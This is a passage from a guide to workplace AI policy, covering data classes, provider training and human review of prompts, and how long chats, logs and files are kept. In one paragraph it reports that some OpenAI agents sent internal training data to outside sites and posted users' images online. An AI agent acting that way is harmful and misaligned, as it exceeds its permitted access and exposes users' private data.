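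A cautious rule is that removing identifiers lowers the data's class by one step at most. The hotel's letter would go from restricted to confidential, so staff could use it in the business account for listed tasks but never in a personal account. BYU-Idaho similarly groups de-identified data with internal and confidential data, which staff may use only with the university's own tools. In the Hong Kong checks, 15 of the 24 organisations used anonymised or pseudonymised data in AI systems, but the regulator counted the two together, so it isn't clear how many used data that nobody could trace back to a person.

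### Outputs

A summary of the guest's letter also contains her health details. Canada treats an AI-generated summary of someone's application as potentially new personal information that needs its own protection. The simplest rule is to give an output the same classification as the most sensitive material that went into it.

Output sometimes needs a higher data classification than the input. For example, a manager who uploads a list of absence dates and asks which employees may have a long-term illness gets back health information that was not in the list and may be wrong.

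In another invented case from the New South Wales regulator, an employee uploads grant applications and a spreadsheet of every applicant's personal information, then asks the tool to pick the best candidates. The tool does not apply the selection criteria and favours certain demographic groups. The employee doesn't check the results, and qualified applicants lose out. A rule on input would have kept the spreadsheet out of the tool, but only a rule on output would have required someone to check the ranking.

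Staff should save an output they need where the company keeps that kind of record, so that the usual deletion date applies. The hotel's summary belongs in the complaint file. Canada regards most material from everyday drafting and translation as transitory, but requires public servants to document activities and decisions of business value.

A company could reasonably ask for less labelling than the Future of Privacy Forum does. If every internal email that AI helped to polish carried a label, readers would soon ignore the labels. Labels matter more when the work goes to a customer or when a colleague will rely on it without checking. Canada's minimum is to name the system and version.

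### Meeting recorders, browser assistants and connected tools

Under the Hong Kong checklist, employers should specify what staff may enter into AI tools. This assumes that a person chooses the input, which is less and less true.

A meeting recorder captures whatever people say, and nobody can classify a conversation in advance. Staff should therefore classify a meeting by the most sensitive subject on its agenda and stop recording if the discussion turns to something more sensitive. The third Samsung employee used a transcription app before ChatGPT, so two outside companies may have received the meeting's contents, and a policy that mentions only chatbots would not cover the transcription app. Palo Alto University requires that participants know AI is in use and that staff handle recordings and transcripts under its data classification rules.

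Colorado State University's *Generative AI Tools at CSU* lets staff use AI meeting notes in Microsoft Teams for $29 per user per year. The conversations stay within the university's Microsoft environment. Staff may use other AI tools only with non-sensitive, public information. These rules don't bind visitors who bring their own recorders, so the host has to ask them about recording.

AI agents increase the risk of exposing data. In its August 2026 guidance, the PCPD (2026) warns that they typically start with broad access to files, emails, account credentials and content stored in the browser. If a browser assistant can read every open tab, an employee who asks it to tidy up a press release may also expose the payroll page in the next tab. It makes sense to classify such an assistant by the most sensitive information it can reach. Staff could use it in a separate browser profile that is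 not logged in to payroll or customer systems.

The same goes for a chatbot connected to company files. The question "What did we agree with our supplier?" contains no secrets, but the tool may fetch the contract to answer it. Whoever sets up the connection decides which data the tool uses, so the policy should require approval for the connection as well as for the tool. The regulator recommends giving an agent only the access it needs for the task, never administrator rights, and considering different access for different departments. It also recommends logging what the agent did and which data it used, and checking the source of any plugin (an add-on that gives the tool new abilities). Where an agent's decision could significantly affect people, a person should keep final control, for instance before the agent sends personal data to outsiders or permanently deletes it.

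This guidance also fills part of the checklist's gap on retention. It recommends a maximum retention period for personal data in an agent's conversation history, temporary copies and long-term memory. Without a limit, these could still contain the guest's allergy long after the hotel had closed her complaint.

### A ban or permission by class

Many employers will want to replace the whole table with the rule "never enter confidential data". The rule is easy to remember, requires no knowledge of contracts and remains safe if the provider changes its terms. It is nearly enough for a small firm with no business account, because only the table's personal account column applies to its staff. Such a firm should also ban entering internal and personal data, which staff may not think of as confidential.

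The ban makes much less sense for an employer that has paid for a business account. Code and legal text made up about half of the sensitive material in Harmonic's annual count, and programmers and lawyers want help with this work. Under a strict ban, the company would be paying for a tool that these staff could hardly use. Staff would also have to decide for themselves what "confidential" means, and those under pressure would probably interpret it narrowly.

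Permission by class works only if the company has classified its information and staff know the classes. The New South Wales regulator notes that IT teams also need classified and labelled data to enforce a ban on uploading personal information. Staff will put some documents in the wrong class, and sixteen cells are too many to remember.

For a company with a business account, setting permissions by data class is still the better choice, provided that staff see a much simpler version than the people who approve tools. The University of Waterloo's *Safeguards for working with AI tools* sums up the rule for staff as "Classify Before You Paste". The policy can also include a few absolute bans, such as the one on passwords, and staff who are unsure should assume the strictest class and ask.

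### A model clause

The clause below is for a company with a business account. The company would list each tool's details separately, including the provider's retention period stated in the contract.

> Staff may use only the AI tools on the company's approved list, and only through the type of account shown there. The list does not cover personal accounts, even paid ones. Staff must check the class of any information before entering it. They may enter public and internal information into any tool on the list. They may enter confidential information only into tools that the list marks for it, only for the tasks shown, and only as much as the task needs. They may enter restricted information, such as health details, only if the AI lead has approved that use in writing. Staff must never enter passwords or access keys. Removing names does not make information public, and a restricted document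 with its identifying details removed must be treated as confidential. Staff must give each output the class of the most sensitive material that they entered or the tool read, and check the output before relying on it. They must save what they need in the company's records, then delete the chat unless the legal team has told them to keep it. They may connect an AI tool to company files, email, a browser or a meeting only if the list allows it, and they must tell everyone present before starting a recorder. Staff who are unsure of the class must treat the information as restricted and ask the AI lead. Staff who enter something by mistake must tell the AI lead the same day. The disciplinary policy applies to breaches, and the company will take prompt reporting into account.

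## Whether the provider trains on or reads what staff enter

The type of account matters so much in these rules partly because it determines what the provider may do with the text staff enter. The provider may want to train its models on the text, and some of its employees or contractors may be able to read it. These are separate permissions, so switching off training does not necessarily prevent people from reading the text.

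### How a prompt becomes training data

*Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) gives a useful outside description of the process. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada wrote it with the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. It covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began.

OpenAI first trained these models to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, more than 99% of it from public web pages. It then fine-tuned them, which means training them on a smaller set of examples to improve their answers. These examples included a subset of users' conversations and material from human trainers. Before using a conversation, OpenAI separated the text from the user's account and used another company's filter to remove certain kinds of identifying information.

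Anthropic takes similar steps for Claude. According to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, it automatically separates chats from the user's ID and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data.

These steps protect personal data better than business secrets. Samsung's code for spotting defective equipment apparently names nobody, so a filter for names and phone numbers would presumably miss it. Detaching the account does little to anonymise a meeting transcript in which colleagues address each other by name. Even for personal data, three of the four Canadian regulators found that OpenAI's measures at the time were not enough to keep sensitive information out of the chats it trained on.

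Training adjusts the model's parameters, the huge set of numbers that determine its output. Each example changes many of them slightly, and later examples change them again, so the pasted code is not stored in one place where an engineer could find and delete it. The sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it, which is expensive. The US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete algorithms along with the personal data used to train them, but none was a large chatbot developer.

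Opting out therefore mainly affects future training, and providers differ on whether it covers older chats. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, switching training off also keeps a user's older stored chats out of future training runs, but not out of runs that have already started or models that already exist. OpenAI promises only that new conversations won't be used for training.

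### The Stanford study

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the privacy policies for six consumer chatbots, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By one estimate, these companies have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The Stanford team collected 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and classified their contents by hand, using categories mainly from the California Consumer Privacy Act, a state law that requires companies to disclose what personal information they collect and why.

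The main finding was that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is clear for Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon's privacy policies did not mention AI training, so the team relied on a notice inside the chatbot. Anthropic still asked users to opt in when the team collected the policies in May 2025, but is included because it announced a change before the study came out.

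The team read policies and did not see any training data. A provider that reserves the right to train on chats may use only some of them, as OpenAI did for its earlier models. The study is good evidence of what users have agreed to, and an employer needs to know this because it can't check what happened to a particular chat.

Google said it might train on files that users upload, while Microsoft excluded their contents from training, so an employer can't assume that the rule for typed text also covers attachments. The team needed six documents to establish OpenAI's practices. Someone who reads only the main privacy policy before approving a tool could easily miss important terms.

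### Personal accounts in late 2026

| Personal account | Trains on chats by default? | What the provider may still train on after an opt-out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Any conversation in which the user rates a response |
| Claude | Yes, since autumn 2025 | Conversations the user sends as feedback; conversations flagged for safety review, for safety models |
| Gemini | Yes, for users aged 18 or over | Feedback, with the last 24 hours of chats |

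According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, individual ChatGPT users can opt out of training in the settings or through a privacy portal. Temporary Chats are not used for training. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, has a separate control for training on "full environments" that neither opt-out changes, so a programmer who has switched off training in ChatGPT may still be sharing more than they realise through Codex.

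Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer Claude chats only if the user had opted in. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on new chats and coding sessions unless the user opted out. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online services' terms. Anthropic describes this as the user's choice, and existing users did have to choose a setting to keep using Claude after 8 October 2025.

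The change also covered old chats that a user resumed, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025). An employee who asked one more question in an old chat could therefore bring that chat under the new terms. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user allows training and for about 30 days otherwise. The later changes listed in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, up to July 2026, left both the user's choice about training and the five-year period in place.

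**Gemini.** Google trains on Gemini chats while the Keep Activity setting is on. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), which contributors to the privacy site anoni.net based on Google's help pages as of November 2026, found no option to keep chat history without also allowing training. An employee who relies on old Gemini chats therefore has a reason to leave training on. ChatGPT has offered these as separate choices since 2024.

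The researchers also found nothing in Google's documents that treats paying subscribers differently. By contrast, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reported in *Position* that Google did not use paying subscribers' prompts to improve its products. Paying for a personal ChatGPT or Claude plan makes no difference either.

Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok also use consumer chats by default, according to Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026), while Meta's rules vary by country and include a right to object in the European Union. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists all three among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses. These terms change often, so it makes more sense for a policy to keep work off personal accounts than to list each provider's settings.

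An employer can't see the settings on an employee's personal account. In September 2026 some ChatGPT users reported that their training setting had turned itself back on after an app update or a change of plan. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, collects these reports, which are unverified forum posts. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. Even if all the users were mistaken, a rule that depends on every employee having the right setting is weak.

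Regulators may push providers towards stricter defaults. Canada's federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators found that OpenAI should have asked for express consent before training on chats, and Quebec's said that training should have been off by default. These findings concerned users' own consent, though, and an employee who agrees to training can hardly consent for other people mentioned in the chat, such as a hotel guest with an allergy.

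### Business accounts and the API

OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. This has been the default for its API since 1 March 2023, and it now also covers ChatGPT Business and Enterprise and the versions for education and healthcare. Samsung's chip division let its staff use ChatGPT ten days after the API change, but that change didn't cover ChatGPT itself, so the engineers' code came under the rules for individuals.

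Google promises business customers, in its contract as well as on its help pages, that it will not train its generative models on their data without their prior permission or instruction. The promise covers only qualifying editions of Google Workspace, its suite of office software, so an employer should check which edition it has before relying on the promise. Anthropic's commercial terms also prohibit training on customer content.

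If a provider broke these promises, a customer would find it very hard to tell, because it can't inspect the training data. But the provider would be in breach of contract with many large companies at once, and Google also has independent auditors check its practices. An employer with a business account therefore has good reason not to worry much about training, provided that nobody has changed the default.

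OpenAI's settings page lets API customers opt in to training on their data, and an administrator who does so affects everyone whose data passes through that account. A policy that says "our provider does not train on our data" should also say who may change that setting.

### Ways around the default

**Feedback buttons** are the easiest exception to trigger by accident. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, including anything pasted in earlier. Mireshghallah and Li point out that choosing between two suggested responses can have a similar effect. When a Gemini user gives feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats, including any uploads and data from connected services in them. An employee who complains about one bad answer might therefore also share an unrelated document from that morning.

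Those rules apply to consumer accounts, but feedback can also expose company data on a business account. *Claude Privacy Settings Guide*, which Martisiute wrote for a company that sells privacy services, lists feedback and bug reports as exceptions to Anthropic's rule against training on commercial customers' data. A lawyer on Claude Enterprise who clicks thumbs-down because Claude misread a contract may be sending Anthropic the contract. Google says it doesn't use Workspace customers' feedback to train the models behind the service, but it may keep that feedback for up to 18 months. In apps such as Gmail and Docs, the feedback can include the prompt and the source document if the user leaves the boxes ticked.

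An employer should ask each provider what data the button for rating responses sends and whether an administrator can disable it. If the answer is unclear, the simplest rule is that staff don't rate responses in conversations that contain anything confidential.

**Sharing programmes** require a deliberate choice to join, but the person who joins may not have the authority to do so. For example, Anthropic counts joining its Trusted Tester Program as opting in to training, and OpenAI accepts shared data from API customers who give feedback in the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. A developer who wants early access to a new feature may see the terms as a formality.

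**Using the wrong account** is probably the biggest gap. The provider applies the terms of whichever account the user is logged in to, and the screens can look much alike. People who have both personal and company accounts can easily mix them up, for example in a browser logged in to both an employee's own Google account and the company's. Coding assistants are riskier still, because the programmer may log in once and then not think about the account for months.

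### Who may read a prompt

Google is the most explicit about human reading. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains that reviewers, some from outside companies, read a subset of personal users' chats, judge whether the answers were poor or harmful, and suggest better ones. The notice does not give the size of the subset. Google disconnects the chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but the contributors to anoni.net infer that any names typed into the chat remain. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

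Turning off Keep Activity stops reviewers from reading future chats to improve the product, unless the user sends feedback. Reviewers can still read chats to protect Google, its users or the public. The same is true of temporary chats.

Authorised OpenAI staff may read consumer chats for reasons that include support, legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improving the models. OpenAI logs this access and limits it to people who need it, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. *Claude privacy*, a guide from the privacy company Anonyome, quotes Anthropic as saying that its employees can't access conversations by default, though people may review flagged ones.

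People can sometimes be identified from a chat even after the account name is removed. King and colleagues describe journalists' interviews with contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifiable information, and the journalists identified at least one person from the material.

Business terms limit who can read content much more tightly, but they rarely rule out human access. Google says no person reviews Workspace customers' content without permission. Anthropic lets some employees and advisers see commercial customers' content on a need-to-know basis. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, and under some arrangements a human reviewer can see flagged material.

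Human review of what staff enter can be a problem even if the provider never trains on it. Suppose a client's contract forbids a consultancy to show the client's plans to anyone outside the project. If an outside reviewer reads a chat containing the plans, someone outside the project has seen them, even if the text is never used for training. The person approving a tool should therefore check the provider's contract for terms on access by people as well as for a no-training clause.

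Google and OpenAI both tell consumers not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Staff can apply that test to a personal account without knowing anything about contracts.

### How likely training is to expose a secret

Many companies ban these tools for fear that a model will learn a company secret and repeat it to a competitor. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word endlessly could make it output passages of its training data, including some people's contact details. The passages they could confirm came from the public web, so the experiment doesn't show how often ChatGPT would leak a chat.

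For pasted text to reach a competitor in this way, several things have to happen:

1. The provider has to choose the conversation for training.
2. The filter has to miss the secret.
3. The model has to memorise the text closely enough to reproduce it, which is much less likely for something that occurs once than for something that occurs many times.
4. Somebody has to write a prompt that brings it out.
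5. That person has to recognise it as real, since models also make up convincing text.

The combined chance is probably tiny for a paragraph that one employee pasted once. It is higher for text that many staff paste repeatedly, such as a standard contract or a block of code containing the same access key. A key also takes fewer steps to misuse, because someone who finds one can simply try it.

Providers also train their models not to repeat personal data. This should reduce the risk, but OpenAI acknowledged to the Canadian regulators that its models would sometimes disclose personal information in their answers. The regulators found that the categories OpenAI tried to block were narrower than the law's definition of personal information. This training would also do little to protect confidential information that isn't personal, such as a chip design.

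A leak in September 2026 showed that training data can get out without any memorisation. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. In 53 cases, the agents took images that people had put into ChatGPT and posted them to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. All the images came from users who had not opted out of training. OpenAI had most of the images removed, but was still trying to remove the rest at the time of the report.

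The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked* reports that 53 images leaked, a very small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and that OpenAI declined to say whether they were AI-generated or identified real people. The way they leaked is more worrying than the number. When a provider selects a chat for training, it makes the text available in more of its systems, and the text can leak from any of them. That risk is a better argument for opting out than the fear of a model reciting secrets. OpenAI emphasised that it excludes business data from training by default, so business customers' images would not have been in the training data unless an administrator had opted in.

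Mireshghallah and Li go further and argue that memorisation is only a small part of the privacy problem. They describe four other ways in which personal data gets exposed:

- The provider suffers a breach, or collects chats under terms that users have not really understood.
- An AI agent with access to files or email passes their contents to an outsider.
- A model infers something private, such as where a person lives, from harmless-looking text.
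- A model gathers scattered public facts about one person into a profile.

They also reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92% dealt with memorisation of training data or cryptographic protection for chats, and less than 8% covered agents, inference and profiles.

The 92% combines two topics, so it does not show that nearly all the research is about memorisation. Paper counts also reflect what researchers find interesting or easy to test, so they are weak evidence of which harms are most common. Still, the argument fits the Samsung leaks, in which the company lost control of its code before any training could have happened. An employer that only buys a business account and confirms that training is off has dealt with one of the less likely ways to lose a secret.

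### A model clause on training and reading

This clause adds to the clause on tools and data, and assumes the company has a business account. A small firm that lets staff use personal accounts for public information should also tell them to first turn off the setting that lets the provider train on what they enter.

> Before entering anything, staff must check that they are logged in to their company account. Only the AI lead may allow a provider to use company data for training, testing or research, and must record each permission. Staff must not join a provider's testing or data-sharing programme with a company account. They must not rate responses, choose between alternative responses or send bug reports in a conversation that contains confidential or restricted information, unless the tool is marked as safe for this on the approved list. Staff must assume that someone at the provider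 may read what they enter, even if training is off. The duty to report mistakes also covers company information entered through a personal account, even if the person has deleted the chat.

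## Where copies are stored and for how long

Even if a provider never trains on prompts, it usually stores them for a time, often in more than one place. Staff see only the saved chat. Deleting that chat may leave a file saved elsewhere, a connected service's copy and the employer's own log, each with its own retention period.

If an employee pastes a supplier's contract into an AI tool on 1 March and asks how the company could end the contract early, the employer needs to know which copies exist before it can work out when the last one will be deleted.

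### The copies one prompt can leave

The table lists eight kinds of copy, though a single prompt rarely leaves all of them. The retention periods are for OpenAI's products and come from its documentation as of November 2026.

| Copy | Why it exists | When it disappears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saved chat | The user can return to it | Within 30 days of the user deleting it |
| Abuse-monitoring log | OpenAI checks it for misuse | Within 30 days, with exceptions |
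| Application state | An API feature needs it in order to work | After ten minutes, a month or never, depending on the feature |
| Uploaded file | The user or a program can use it again | After someone deletes the file itself |
| Cache | The model can process a repeated text faster | Within 24 hours |
| Backup | OpenAI can recover lost data | Up to 30 days after the original |
| Connected service's copy | An outside tool did part of the work | When that company deletes it |
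| Employer's own copy | The employer monitors or archives AI use | When the employer deletes it |

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not delete files saved in the areas called Library and Space. Files in a shared project stay until someone deletes the file or the project, or until they reach the employer's retention limit. If a colleague has built a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT set up for one task) and given it a contract as background, the contract stays until someone deletes that GPT.

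Archiving a chat only hides it. If ChatGPT fetched a document from a connected service such as Google Drive, the data remains in the conversation even after the user disconnects the service, according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*. The user has to delete the conversation to remove the data.

An AI tool can also send data to outside services. A company's AI contract assistant might send a clause to a translation service, whose retention policy then applies to its copy. Deleting the chat does not delete that copy, and the employer's contract with OpenAI does not cover it.

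The cache is the least worrying copy. It stores, in encrypted form, the numbers the model calculated while processing a prompt, so that the model does not have to repeat the work when the next prompt begins with the same text. Someone who asks ten questions about one long contract therefore gets faster answers.

Employers often forget that monitoring staff use of AI tools for leaks can create another copy of the leaked data. With the right settings, Microsoft's compliance software can capture what staff type into ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek, including the consumer versions, and store it in a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox.

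### What OpenAI's API keeps

OpenAI creates abuse-monitoring logs by default for most uses of its API. These logs may contain the prompt, the response and the results of automatic checks on both. OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if the company needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

Application state depends on which feature the company's programmers chose:

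| API feature | What it does | How long OpenAI stores the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat Completions | Answers one request at a time | Not at all, except audio answers for an hour |
| Responses | Answers requests and can use tools such as web search | 30 days or more by default |
| Responses in background mode | Prepares a slow answer for later collection | About ten minutes if the program has switched storage off |
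| Conversations | Saves a continuing conversation | Until the customer deletes it |
| Files | Stores documents for later use | Until the customer deletes them or they reach a set expiry date |
| Batches | Processes many requests together | Until the customer deletes them |
| Audio transcription | Turns speech into text | Not at all, and without a log |

The Responses feature is the most likely to mislead. OpenAI's summary table lists its application state as "None, see below for exceptions". The main exception, further down the page, is the default setting, under which OpenAI stores the response for at least 30 days. A programmer can switch storage off for each request, but has to know that it is on by default.

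A log kept for "up to" 30 days should be gone after a month, while a response stored for "at least" 30 days may last longer. For saved conversations, OpenAI keeps even the monitoring data until the customer deletes the conversation. With the older Assistants feature, OpenAI removes data from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes it, and keeps it indefinitely if the customer doesn't.

Anthropic's documentation is less consistent. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API prompts and outputs within 30 days. But according to *API and data retention*, it doesn't keep them by default, except those sent to its newest models. An employer should plan for 30 days, because Anthropic sells zero data retention as a special arrangement, which would have little point if it already kept nothing.

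Storage and retention also depend on how a company accesses the model. If it uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon handles the data and Amazon's retention rules apply.

### Where the provider stores them

Data residency is a commitment to store, and sometimes to process, data in a chosen region. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions to eligible customers of its API and of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare.

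Storage and processing can take place in different regions. OpenAI processes API requests in the customer's chosen region only if that region is the United States, Europe or, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. A British company that chooses the United Kingdom gets storage there, but OpenAI may process its prompts and temporarily store them outside the UK. The regional storage commitment also excludes account details, usage statistics and support requests, so if an employee pastes part of a contract into a support request, that text probably leaves the chosen region. A policy should not rely on this setting to promise that "all data stays in the UK".

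### What zero data retention removes

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a setting for particular products, and a customer needs the provider's approval to get it. Companies often mistakenly take it to mean that the provider keeps nothing.

OpenAI offers zero data retention (ZDR) only to approved API customers, who must accept additional requirements and take responsibility for making sure that their users follow OpenAI's usage rules. Under ZDR, OpenAI keeps the customer's prompts and outputs out of its abuse-monitoring logs. It also treats every request as if the program had switched storage off, even if the program switched it on.

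OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which does only the first of these. If a company has it and uses the Responses API with the default settings, OpenAI still stores the responses for a month. The two names are easy to confuse, so the contract should specify which one the company has.

Anthropic promises customers with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement that it won't store prompts or outputs after returning the answer. It offers this for its API and for the Claude Code programming assistant, but not for ordinary chats in Claude Team or Enterprise. Each organisation within a company needs its own approval, so the parent's arrangement does not cover a subsidiary with a separate account.

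Several things survive ZDR:

- **Features that store data by design.** OpenAI's Files, Conversations and Batches keep data until someone deletes it, whether or not ZDR is on. Anthropic keeps batches for 29 days and files until the customer deletes them or they expire.
- **Cached data.** OpenAI may still hold it for up to 24 hours.
- **Outside services.** ZDR does not bind a third-party tool that receives part of the prompt.
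- **Flagged material.** OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material. If the scan finds a possible case, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review. Anthropic may keep prompts and outputs for up to two years if its safety systems flag them, and Anthropic also retains the results of those automatic checks.
- **Some models.** Anthropic's newest ones, such as Claude Fable 5.2, normally require 30 days' retention, as Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets out, with temporary exceptions for some customers.

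Features that store data by design are the most common trap because they can do so without any visible error. Anthropic warns ZDR customers not to rely on the API to block features that fall outside the arrangement. Requests to use them usually succeed, and Anthropic stores the data under each feature's normal rules, so ZDR customers have to do most of the blocking in their own software. But under Anthropic's arrangement for American health data, the API mostly rejects requests for features that aren't covered and returns an error.

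OpenAI lets a company apply zero data retention (ZDR) to the whole organisation and then disable it for a single project. So even if a company's account has ZDR, the tool its staff are using may not.

### Business chat accounts

Most staff use only a chat window, not the API. In a chat window, the saved chat is usually the copy that lasts longest, and it is often kept indefinitely by default.

| Product | If nobody changes the settings | Limits the employer can set |
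| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Business | Until the user deletes it | None |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Until the user deletes it | 90 days or more |
| Claude Team | Until the user deletes it | None |
| Claude Enterprise | Until the user deletes it | 30 days or more |
| Gemini app for business | 18 months | 3, 18 or 36 months |
| Gemini in Gmail, Docs and similar apps | Depends on the employer's settings | 90, 540 or 1,080 days, or no limit |
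| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Depends on the employer's retention policies | One day or more, with delays |

OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025, last updated May 2026) gives 90 days as the minimum retention setting for ChatGPT Enterprise. An employer therefore can't use this setting to keep a policy promise to delete all AI chats after 30 days. OpenAI lists control over retention as a feature of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, but not of ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller companies. A firm on that plan has to rely on staff to delete their own chats.

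Claude Enterprise allows a shorter retention limit than ChatGPT, but the period restarts whenever someone uses the chat. According to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, opening a chat counts as use. A chat that a manager opens every two weeks would therefore never reach a 30-day limit.

Chats inside a Claude project follow the project's retention limit instead of the chat limit. Unless the employer also sets a limit for projects, those chats are kept indefinitely. An administrator who sets a 30-day limit for chats could unknowingly keep years of conversations in projects.

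Using Claude Code or Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office tasks, creates another copy. Anthropic stores transcripts of sessions on users' own computers for six years by default, for employers that need to check or search them. If the employer has set a finite limit for conversations, that limit applies instead. The transcripts can include code, which Harmonic found staff exposing most.

**Gemini.** Google has separate settings for the Gemini app and for the Gemini panel inside Gmail, Docs and its other office software. If the employer turns off conversation history in the app, Google still saves new chats for up to 72 hours. In the panel, the retention period runs from the last message added or edited, according to Google's *Manage Gemini in Workspace conversation history settings*, so just reading a chat doesn't appear to extend it. Administrators can also stop users from deleting conversations,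 which helps with record-keeping but means that an employee can't remove a mistake without help. If an employee pastes Gemini's answer into a document, that text follows the rules for the document.

Microsoft 365 Copilot stores prompts and responses in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, which the employer's compliance staff can search. An employer can set a rule to delete them after one day, but deletion may take 16 days: one day under the rule, up to seven until an automatic job moves the message to a second hidden folder, at least one day there, and up to seven more until the job runs again. The chat may disappear from the user's screen before then. When someone leaves the company, messages under a retention policy stay in an inactive mailbox.

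Some of what Copilot produces is stored outside the mailbox. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, lists the locations. Pages, documents made with Copilot, are stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, and need a separate retention rule. No retention rule covers Copilot's "memories", the facts it saves about a user for later chats. They remain after the user deletes the chat they came from, until the user or an administrator removes them separately.

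Feedback can extend retention on a business account too. If an employee clicks thumbs-down in Claude, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years, even if the employer's limit for chats is 30 days.

### One contract, four routes

The employee pastes the supplier's contract as text on 1 March. She never deletes anything, no outside service is involved and no filter flags the text. The table shows which copies OpenAI would then hold. In the API rows, she uses a contract tool that her company built on the Responses feature.

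| Route | 2 March | 1 April | A year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal ChatGPT account | Saved chat, perhaps also a training copy | The same | The same |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, 90-day limit | Saved chat | Saved chat | None |
| API, default settings | Log, stored response, perhaps cached data | Perhaps the stored response | None |
| API with ZDR | Perhaps cached data | None | None |

**Personal account.** The chat stays in her account until she deletes it, even after she leaves the company. If training was on, OpenAI may also have detached a copy from her account, and deleting the chat would not remove that copy. Claude also keeps chats until the user deletes them, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, but Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period.

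**Business account.** If the 90-day limit runs from 1 March, it ends on 30 May. If she had uploaded the contract and saved it to the Library, a backup could last until 29 June. Without the limit, the saved chat would still be there a year later, as in the personal account, but here the employer could have it deleted.

Other business tools would keep the chat for different periods. Claude Enterprise with a 30-day limit would delete it soon after 31 March if nobody had reopened it. The Gemini app on its default setting would keep it until September of the following year.

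With the API, the log should be deleted by 31 March, but OpenAI stores the response for at least 30 days, so the response could still be there on 1 April. Here zero data retention (ZDR) shortens the time the provider keeps copies by about a month, which is useful for merger plans but matters little for an ordinary supply contract. For most companies, setting a retention limit on a business account that has none would remove far more old data than buying ZDR.

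If the programmers upload the contract through the Files feature instead of sending its text with the request, OpenAI keeps the file until someone deletes it, even with ZDR. OpenAI would then still have a complete copy of the contract a year later, even though this route looked the safest. Programmers can avoid this by setting an expiry date when they upload the file.

The table also leaves out the company's own copies, such as the contract tool's logs, which could outlast everything that OpenAI holds.

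### When the employer has to keep a record

Short retention limits what can leak, but it can also destroy data that the employer is obliged to keep. Microsoft's *Configure Retention Policies for AI Prompts and Responses* warns that, without a policy, AI data may disappear before legal staff can reach it or stay longer than the rules allow.

US federal law defines an agency record by its content and purpose, whatever its format, and the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) applies this definition to AI platforms. Private companies' record-keeping duties depend on the country, the industry and the kind of document, and few of the rules were written with chatbots in mind.

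American regulators have not settled whether securities firms must keep AI prompts and responses as records, according to Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses*. In the article's hypothetical example, a compliance officer uses a personal ChatGPT account to write one of the firm's supervisory procedures. The procedure turns out to lack key elements, and the regulator asks who wrote it. The chat that would show this is in an account the firm doesn't control, and the officer may have deleted it. The article advises cautious firms to consider limiting business use of AI to approved, supervised tools that preserve prompts and outputs.

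Other companies can reasonably decide whether to keep an output by looking at how staff use it. The law firm K&L Gates, in a text reposted by the National Law Review, suggests that AI material can become a business record when employees rely on it or copy it into other records. If the purchasing department ends the supplier's contract on the basis of ChatGPT's summary, the summary probably belongs in the contract file. If the employee only used the summary to find the right page, it isn't worth keeping.

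If the supplier disputes the termination in November, a 90-day limit would have removed the chat long before, and nobody could show what the summary had said about the notice period. The original contract would still establish the notice period, but not why the company got it wrong.

For most companies, keeping every chat for as long as the strictest retention rule demands would mean storing years of trivial questions and mistakenly pasted secrets for the sake of a few useful records. They would also have to protect the archive. The approach is simple, though, and a securities firm may have little choice.

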